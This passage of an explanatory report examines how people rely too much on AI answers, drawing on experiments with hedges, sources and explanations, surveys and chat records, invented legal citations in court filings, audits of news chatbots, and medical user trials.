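The software hedged randomly chosen answers, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedging seems to have helped by making people check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Since half of the AI's answers were wrong, the extra checking was often useful. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again.

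### Being more careful and telling right from wrong

A cue can reduce overreliance by making people more cautious about every answer, as the random hedges did, or by helping them question mainly the wrong answers.

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. An employee who doubts an answer asks the finance department, which costs $2 of working time and always settles the question. At first the employee accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong answers. A general warning lowers both rates to 60%. With a more informative cue, the employee accepts 90% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones.

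| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions to finance | Total cost if each accepted error costs $5 | Total cost if each costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 72 | 18 | 10 | $110 | $380 |
| General warning | 48 | 12 | 40 | $140 | $320 |
| Informative cue | 72 | 8 | 20 | $80 | $200 |

The general warning adds 30 questions to finance and catches six more errors. That is five questions, or $10, for each error, so the warning saves money only if an error costs more than $10. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, catching one more error would take 20 questions and cost $40. The informative cue adds ten questions and catches ten errors. It therefore saves money whenever an error costs more than the $2 needed to check an answer, however accurate the chatbot is. (If errors cost less than that, nobody should be checking at all.)

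In the medical experiment, a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92% to 89% when the AI was right and raised it from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong. On these figures, first-person hedges on every answer would lower participants' overall accuracy if the system were right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. These estimates are imprecise and come from an exploratory analysis, but a warning that works well in an experiment where the AI is wrong half the time may not suit a product that is wrong one time in twenty.

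A model with a well-calibrated confidence score can still have to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of such a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To lower its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, it would have to withhold more than half of its right answers, because the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

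### Explanations and sources

Unlike a hedge, an explanation or a source gives users something to examine. Some of the researchers behind the medical experiment later compared explanations with sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each participant saw right and wrong answers from a fictional model called Theta, with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

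The first two rows of the table show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two combine these results to estimate how often participants would be right overall, assuming people would react the same way to a more accurate model.

| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
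| Participants' accuracy, Theta right half the time | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| Participants' accuracy, Theta right nine times in ten | 63% | 72% | 69% | 74% |

Explanations made users more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, so they helped users distinguish the two. Sources alone were the best option in the experiment, where Theta was right half the time. With a model that was right nine times in ten, sources and an explanation together would do better, because the additional right answers users accepted would outweigh the few additional wrong ones.

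Without either cue, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is probably because the researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly. On such questions, the wrong answer tends to look more plausible than the right one.

The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users cannot take for granted. Only 119 of the 308 participants clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, participants were right only 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which would be a problem if the links were poor.

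#### Reasoning traces

Many recent models display a *reasoning trace*, the text they generate on the way to an answer. The trace may not accurately show how the model reached its answer, but users easily assume that it does. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had arrived at its answers.

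A 2026 experiment tested how reasoning traces affected participants who could not verify the solution. Both the traces and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept the model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Of the formats tested, only an argument for the answer shown alongside an argument against it made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A likely reason is that a single explanation supports the answer whether or not it is right, so its presence doesn't help readers judge the answer, whereas they can compare the strength of two opposing arguments.

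### Visible contradictions

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues had prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations and 83% of those that had other explanations. This comparison is weaker evidence than the results on sources, because the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. The 70% agreement also shows that people can miss, or choose to overlook, a contradiction in a text of under 180 words.

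Whether a single answer contradicts itself is a matter of luck, but a designer can look for contradictions between answers by running the same question several times. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages generated in response to the same question, some of them inconsistent. Inconsistencies lowered readers' opinion of the AI's ability but improved their understanding of the information. The benefit was clearest with two passages, possibly because more text is harder to compare.

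The expense chatbot could do the same. If one run says that a taxi is claimable and another says it isn't, the employee knows to ask. But agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model can repeat a mistake, as Jev did on some of the legal questions. Showing several outputs exposes errors that vary from run to run, but it may make users more confident in wrong answers that are repeated.

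### Three interventions compared

Most of these experiments tested a single kind of cue. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three, using 400 participants and advice generated by GPT-4o. One group saw a standard disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. Another saw coloured highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. A third saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves. The control group got ordinary advice.

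Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered first alone and then again after receiving advice, which was randomly good or bad. The researchers analyzed only cases where the advice differed from the first answer. Their main measure was the *appropriate reliance ratio*, the rate at which people followed helpful advice divided by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means that people followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often. The results below are for the logic questions.

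| | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and unstated answers both significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow less of the helpful advice, and neither ratio was significantly higher than the control group's. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio for the logic questions (p = 0.04), and it had no significant effect on the ratio for the jars. The study made twelve comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks and did not correct for multiple tests. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that appears under every answer. The data still do not rule out a modest improvement in how well people tell good advice from bad, because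 all three ratios for the logic questions were above the control group's and each group gave only about 200 answers per task.

The jar estimates are the clearest example of people becoming more cautious without getting much better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. When the advice left out the final calculation, the share of people who moved their estimate at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Participants also spent much longer on advice without the calculation. Some probably decided that doing it themselves was not worth the effort and kept their first guess.

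On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice. An employee who decides which answers to check by how sure they feel would often check the wrong ones.

### Adapting to the user's trust

A warning that makes everyone more cautious will harm people who already trust the system too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) propose adjusting the support a user gets according to how much they trust the system at that moment. They tested this with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. After each one, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

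The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. A fixed intervention could reduce only one of these kinds of mistake. The adaptive version gave an argument for the AI's answer when trust was low and an argument against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance (overreliance and underreliance together) by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%. Forced pauses at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance, but pauses did not help with underreliance. The approach also worked with a real language model in place of the simulated AI.

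The "up to" figures are the best results from several settings, and each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. The method is also difficult to use in practice, because it relied on people having just reported how much they trusted the system, and their trust was based on feedback after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer moments of high and low trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not do so accurately enough. A company could ask employees to rate their trust from time to time, but without feedback those ratings would be weak evidence of whether the trust was deserved.

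The adaptive system also chose its argument without information about whether its own answer was correct, so it could present an argument against a correct answer and mislead a user who had been right to trust it. The results suggest that the benefits outweighed any such harm on average, presumably because the arguments made people rethink the problem itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already include some of these ideas, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A chatbot that answers questions about meal receipts probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

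Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that state the system's expected accuracy, how they measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people and explain how to interpret the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and repeats the duty to declare it in the instructions. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of "automation bias" (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and override or disregard what it produces.

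A declared accuracy figure may not change much on its own, since it made almost no difference in the age-guessing experiment. Information about where a system fails seems more promising. Similarly, Article 14 requires that overseers can be aware of automation bias, but awareness may only make them more cautious in general, and the article sets no test of whether they catch more errors. Kim and colleagues, whose medical experiment was partly a response to the article's draft, advise regulators to wait for more evidence before imposing blanket rules on how systems express uncertainty.

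Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The first original date has passed, so whether a provider of a recruitment system must comply today depends on the amended text of the Act.

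## Surveys and usage records: which errors people notice and check for

In an experiment, researchers decide which errors people will encounter, and participants know someone is watching. Surveys and records of real conversations cover ordinary use, but surveys depend on people's memory and honesty, and conversation records contain only what people typed.

### What people say about checking

Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask 80,508 users of its chatbot Claude in 159 countries what they wanted and didn't want from AI. Unreliability was their most common concern, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Unreliability Top Concern Among Users, Reveals Anthropic Study*. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Asked 81,000 People What They Want From AI* reports that it came up in 27% of interviews, compared with 22% each for job losses and loss of human autonomy. People named 2.3 concerns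 on average, so these groups overlap. The percentages don't measure how many users know that AI can be unreliable or how many check its answers.

Other surveys have covered checking directly. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites two large ones. KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees rely on AI output without verifying it. The consultancy EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify it. Ryser and colleagues also ran their own online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never.

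These results may conflict less than they seem to. In the smaller survey, 62% of users accepted at least some output unchecked. If KPMG's 66% also includes people who skip checking only some of the time, the two figures nearly agree. But "verify" could mean anything from rereading an answer to finding the original document.

Some people who said they always verified also admitted relying uncritically on AI-written summaries. Ryser and colleagues suggest that time pressure or the complexity of the task may explain such contradictions. Another possible reason is that checking a summary properly means reading the original text, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. One participant, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, began to doubt the summaries only after seeing an example of a *hallucination* (a plausible but false output) in the survey.

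Participants' accounts also show how they choose what to check. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". A user who follows this rule will miss errors that look plausible. Another participant was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they knew too little to judge it. This rule is better because it also covers errors the user would not recognise.

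Of the respondents, 68% said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. These figures measure how many people had recognised a hallucination, because someone who had missed every one would give the same answer as someone who had never encountered one.

For *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, Anthropic interviewed 129 people who had signed up for its courses on using AI. They were unusually experienced and motivated, and most of those who said how often they used AI used it daily. About half (51%) described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a software test, a colleague or another AI system. Sixty-two named something that made checking difficult. The main obstacle was lack of knowledge of the subject, though Anthropic had expected it to be lack of time. One person watched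 gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice.

On a five-point scale, these users rated their ability to know when to verify an answer at 3.9, to judge whether it was correct at 3.7, and to judge whether it was complete at 3.5. The lowest rating, for completeness, fits the earlier example of the missing loan covenants.

The interviews produced 18 substantial accounts of errors that people had missed at first. Half of these people said they had changed how they worked as a result. Some now made Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation, or approved each step of a long task instead of reviewing only the result. People can evidently learn from errors they discover, but the interviews don't include errors they never discovered. Anthropic also notes that people remember dramatic failures better than minor ones.

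### What conversation records show

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) used an AI classifier to check 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 user behaviours, such as questioning Claude's reasoning. In 85.7% of the conversations, users "iterated", meaning that they built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on.

Users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in conversations with iteration as in those without it, a difference of 14.7 percentage points. These figures imply rates of about 18% with iteration and 3% without, or 16% overall. The same calculation gives an overall rate of about 20% for pointing out missing context.

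Some conversations produced an *artifact*, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. The table combines figures from the index and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*. Each figure is the percentage-point difference from conversations without iteration or without an artifact.

| What the user did | With iteration | With an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +23.6 | +14.7 |
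| Gave examples | +22.6 | +13.4 |
| Specified a format | +16.3 | +14.5 |
| Pointed out missing context | +17.1 | −5.2 |
| Questioned the reasoning | +14.7 | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | not given | −3.7 |

Users who wanted an artifact gave Claude more direction, but they questioned the result less and pointed out missing context less often. With 1,209 artifact conversations and 8,621 others, chance is unlikely to explain either difference. Iteration doesn't explain them either, because it was 9.7 percentage points more common in artifact conversations. If iteration had been as strongly associated with questioning in those conversations as in the others, users would have questioned Claude about 1.4 points more often, but they did so 3.1 points less often.

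Anthropic offers three possible explanations. A polished document may look finished, so users see no need to question it. Factual precision may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page. Users may test artifacts elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The data can't separate these explanations, and only the first would be a sign of overreliance.

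The whole study is limited by its reliance on conversation records, which omit checks that people make elsewhere. If an employee confirms the expense chatbot's answer in the company's policy, which is the best possible check, the conversation contains no trace of it. Asking the chatbot to explain its reasoning does count as questioning it, although the experiments in the previous section found that explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing. The interviews suggest that external checks are common among experienced users, so the records probably miss many of them. On the other hand, the sample included only conversations with several exchanges, which excluded people who took a quick answer and left, and they may check less.

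#### Whether experienced users do better

If people learn a system's limits through use, long-standing users should get better results. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. The long-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points among users doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country.

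Some of this gap may exist because less successful users are more likely to quit. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 80%, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group quit within six months and everyone else stays, the average among the remaining users will be about 73%, although nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship problem and says that early adopters may also have been different from the start. Following the same people over time would be a better test of learning.

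Claude also judged whether each conversation was a success, and it may well have counted conversations in which the user accepted a convincing wrong answer and said thank you. The result is therefore some evidence that experienced users get more of what they want from Claude, but little evidence about whether they catch more of its errors.

Conversation records rarely contain the information needed to measure overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that experiments often measure it by how many people abandon their initial answer for the AI system's wrong one. To do the same with a conversation record, a researcher would need to know what the user believed beforehand, whether the chatbot was right, and what the user did afterwards. If an employee asks about a taxi fare, gets an answer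 and leaves, the record looks the same whether the employee followed correct advice, followed wrong advice or ignored the answer.

### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings are one of the few places where outsiders can see what people did with a chatbot's errors. Lawyers must cite earlier decisions to support their legal arguments, and the opposing lawyer and the judge can look them up. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the case became the best-known example of a mistake courts have since seen many times.

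Some kinds of citation errors take much longer to find than others. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors in real filings into five types.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974) | Search for the case |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | A reference given for *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Look up the reference |
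| The page number is wrong | Page 511 in place of page 514 | Open the cited page |
| The quotation is not in the decision | Words attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* | Search the full text |
| The decision does not support the claim | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a point about defamation that it does not contain | Read and understand the decision |

The first error is the easiest to expose, because searching CourtListener, a free database with a large collection of US court decisions, takes about a minute. Filers have given several reasons for not searching.

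Some lawyers did not know that they needed to check AI output. One told a court that he had not checked his quotations because he was unaware that AI often invents legal sources, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. People who represent themselves in court are even less likely to know this, and they usually lack access to the commercial databases that lawyers use. A free database helps only if they know that a chatbot can invent a case with a name, a court, a date and a page number.

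Others thought the software had already checked. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her AI tool was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and verified citations itself. The tool did not verify them, and nonexistent cases appeared in eight filings. She could not have discovered her mistake about what the tool did by reading its output more carefully.

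Lawyers also blame lack of time. Checking a brief with 20 citations for invented cases takes perhaps 20 minutes, but confirming that each decision supports the argument can take hours. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Lawyers in small practices often have heavy caseloads and little support. But these practices also make up much of the US legal profession, so the percentages don't show that their lawyers are more likely to file invented citations than lawyers at large firms.

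All these explanations come from people who were hoping for leniency, and ignorance is a better excuse than indifference. Courts also reward candour. When the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026, it wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). The reasons are plausible, but these statements don't show how common each one is.

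People who are told about an error do not always check properly. A lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate description of the cases. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. In another case, a plaintiff got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further hallucinations.

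### What the count of detected cases leaves out

That last case comes from the most widely used record of such incidents, a database that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, but he makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not claim to cover every fake citation.

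The total is the product of three numbers:

cases in the database = N × e × d

N is the number of filings prepared with AI, e is the share that still contained hallucinated material when filed, and d is the share of those that reached the database. A filing reaches the database only if somebody notices the error, the judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. The number of filings submitted with hallucinated material would be about 4,700 if d is one half, and about 117,000 if d is one in fifty. Nobody knows N, e or d, so the error rate can't be calculated from the count.

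The database also gives only a rough idea of the trend. Charlotin recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem because there are so few cases. But some of the fall may reflect delays in adding cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, whereas Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 in late December 2025. About 230 older decisions therefore seem to have been added later, and more from recent months may follow. Judges may also have become less inclined to write about a familiar problem.

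Controlled tests measure more directly how often models invent citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 versions invented about 25% of their citations, the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024 invented 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. A newer model can therefore invent citations more often than an older one, and lawyers who used these models without checking would often have filed invented citations. Charlotin's explanation could still be right, because newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1.

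The researchers counted only the first two types of error in the table above, so the true rates were higher. The database also covers misquoted and misrepresented decisions, but it probably misses more of these than invented ones, because the opposing lawyer or judge has to read the decision to notice the error. If models stop inventing cases and start misdescribing real ones, the database's count could fall even if the harm stays the same.

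Automatic checking can find some of these errors, but it also raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with access to legal databases. It found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. That share would be lower in real filings with fewer errors. The same system also found several citation errors that had gone undetected in briefs that lawyers submitted to state supreme courts before language models were in use.

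The database can't show which groups make the most mistakes either. On 12 October 2026, its US entries included 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers, by Vaquill's count. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases. When it reached 100 entries in October, 64% concerned people without a lawyer and 18% concerned lawyers. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that these figures are not comparative error rates. Calculating such rates would require knowing how many filings each group had prepared with AI, and whether judges check one group's citations more closely.

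### Audits that grade every answer

An audit is not limited to the errors that users notice, because experts examine a whole set of answers, including those that nobody has complained about. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one such evaluation of commercial legal research tools found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of queries, depending on the tool. Some vendors had advertised these tools as free of hallucinations.

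The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised an audit of answers about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

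Unlike Charlotin's count, these percentages have a known denominator. They apply to the questions the broadcasters chose and to the versions available in 2025, so they are not estimates of how often today's chatbots are wrong about the news. Graders could also disagree on some criteria, such as whether an answer gave enough context. The broadcasters had an interest in the result, because chatbots draw on their reporting and compete with them for audiences.

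The high rate of sourcing problems matters because, as the experiment on sources suggested, simply including links can make an answer seem more credible. In court, an opposing lawyer is paid to check the other side's citations, but no one has that job when a person asks a chatbot about an election. The journalists who graded the answers knew the subject and were looking for faults, so the audit can't show how many of these problems an ordinary reader would have noticed.

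## Trials that test the user and the system together

An audit measures how good a system's answers are, but it cannot predict what people will achieve with the system, because users choose what to ask, leave out facts and misjudge what they read. Suppose the expense chatbot correctly answers 95 of a tester's 100 questions, each of which states the amount, the number of guests and whether there is a receipt. Two employees could still fail to claim money they are owed. One asks whether last night's $140 dinner is claimable but forgets to mention that two people ate, so the chatbot applies the $75 limit to one person and answers no. The other gets the right answer along with an irrelevant warning about alcohol, and decides not to claim.

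Trials with users therefore compare three quantities:

- *Person alone* is how often people decide correctly without the system, using whatever they would otherwise use.
- *System alone* is how often the system is right when a researcher gives it the whole task directly.
- *Both together* is how often people decide correctly with the system's help.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists two comparisons as common in trials with doctors. One compares a person using the system with a person working alone, which shows whether the system helps. The other compares a person using the system with the system alone, which shows how much the person worsens or improves its results.

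The system's own score also depends on how the researcher questions it. A study in *Nature Medicine* found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test forced the chatbot to pick a letter from A to D and stopped it from asking questions, which is not how the public uses it.

### Medical chatbots and the public

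*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial that measured all three quantities. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to respond to medical scenarios as if they were happening at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

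The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
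| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so a little under half of the control group named one. People with a chatbot therefore did worse at this task than either people or chatbots alone. The four groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all their choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

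The gap of about 60 points between models and users in naming conditions probably exaggerates how much worse the users did. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong conditions carried no penalty. Longer lists therefore scored better, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. For the course of action, which had a single right answer, the gap between model and user was about 20 points for GPT-4o and small enough to be due to chance for Llama 3.

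#### Where the information went

Some information never reached the model, and GPT-4o named a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often in conversation than when it had the full scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less often than the conversations did, by at least another 31 points. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were relevant, so they picked out the relevant suggestions only slightly better than chance.

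Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models' inconsistency made the problem worse. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, signs of a dangerous bleed around the brain. GPT-4o sent one to emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the participant sent to emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which matters medically, but a doctor would probably have asked about it.

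Exam scores did not predict these failures. The models usually passed when tested on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients. Real patients have more reason to take care and can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The scenarios were about common conditions, for which an internet search may work unusually well.

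### Trials with newer models

The three models are now more than two years old, and their successors have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would produce better results for users or only widen the gap. Trials published in 2026 have not settled this, mostly because they measured something else.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting information from users to the model. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information. Among participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, those four were on average 27.6% more accurate at including the right diagnosis in their top five. A standard list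 of questions from medical training worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

Doctors have long relied on such questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 of 80 cases. An interview may recover much of what users leave out. But Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list of diagnoses, and Bean and colleagues' participants lost at least as much accuracy after the chatbot made its suggestions as before.

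*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 US adults. Users of a chatbot designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment felt better prepared than users of a basic chatbot, and clinicians rated the specialized chatbot's conversations as more comprehensive. Neither result measures whether people made better decisions.

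*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) directly compared older and newer models in a setting outside medicine. People searched for live events using a chat that ran on either a small model from April 2025 or one of two leading models, from December 2025 and March 2026. The choice of model made no detectable difference to any of the main outcomes. However, all three models used the same system to retrieve events, so a newer model could improve only the text of the answer.

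People with medical training have gained much more than Bean and colleagues' participants did. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students with a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model found the diagnosis and none of the others did. The students may have known which facts to give the model and recognised good suggestions. The cases also left them a lot of room to improve. Medical training does not remove overreliance, though. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both effects in 736 paired decisions by 46 doctors, who did not know that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong.

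A Chinese trial comes closer to repeating the Oxford one. According to the registry record on Syfrah (2025), it aimed to recruit 6,360 members of the public, who diagnosed a written case unaided and then again with either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine. The researchers also tested four AI models and 33 doctors on the same cases. The trial ended in July 2025, but the record, last updated that November, gives no results. The researchers exclude anyone who finishes in under three minutes with the search engine or under six with the chatbot, which could favour the chatbot by removing more of the careless participants from its group.

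### Radiologists and a classifier

With a classifier, the user does not have to write a question, and the output is a number. The user still has to decide how much weight to give it.

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied professional radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes the largest part of the experiment, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases. They saw the AI's predictions for half of the cases and the patient's clinical history for half, in all four combinations, and estimated the probability of each possible finding. According to Bean and colleagues, the radiologists did no better with the AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists with or without its help.

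Agarwal and colleagues attributed this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image.

In an invented example, 20% of patients have a certain finding. From one patient's X-ray, the radiologist estimates the chance of the finding at 40%, and the AI estimates it at 80%. If the two estimates rested on separate evidence, Bayes' rule would combine them into 91%. If the AI has already picked up everything the radiologist saw, the right answer is still 80%, and a radiologist who goes to 91% has counted the same evidence twice. A radiologist who makes that mistake but also gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, on the log-odds scale, arrives at 73%. Double-counting and underweighting partly cancel out, so the final figure does not reveal either error.

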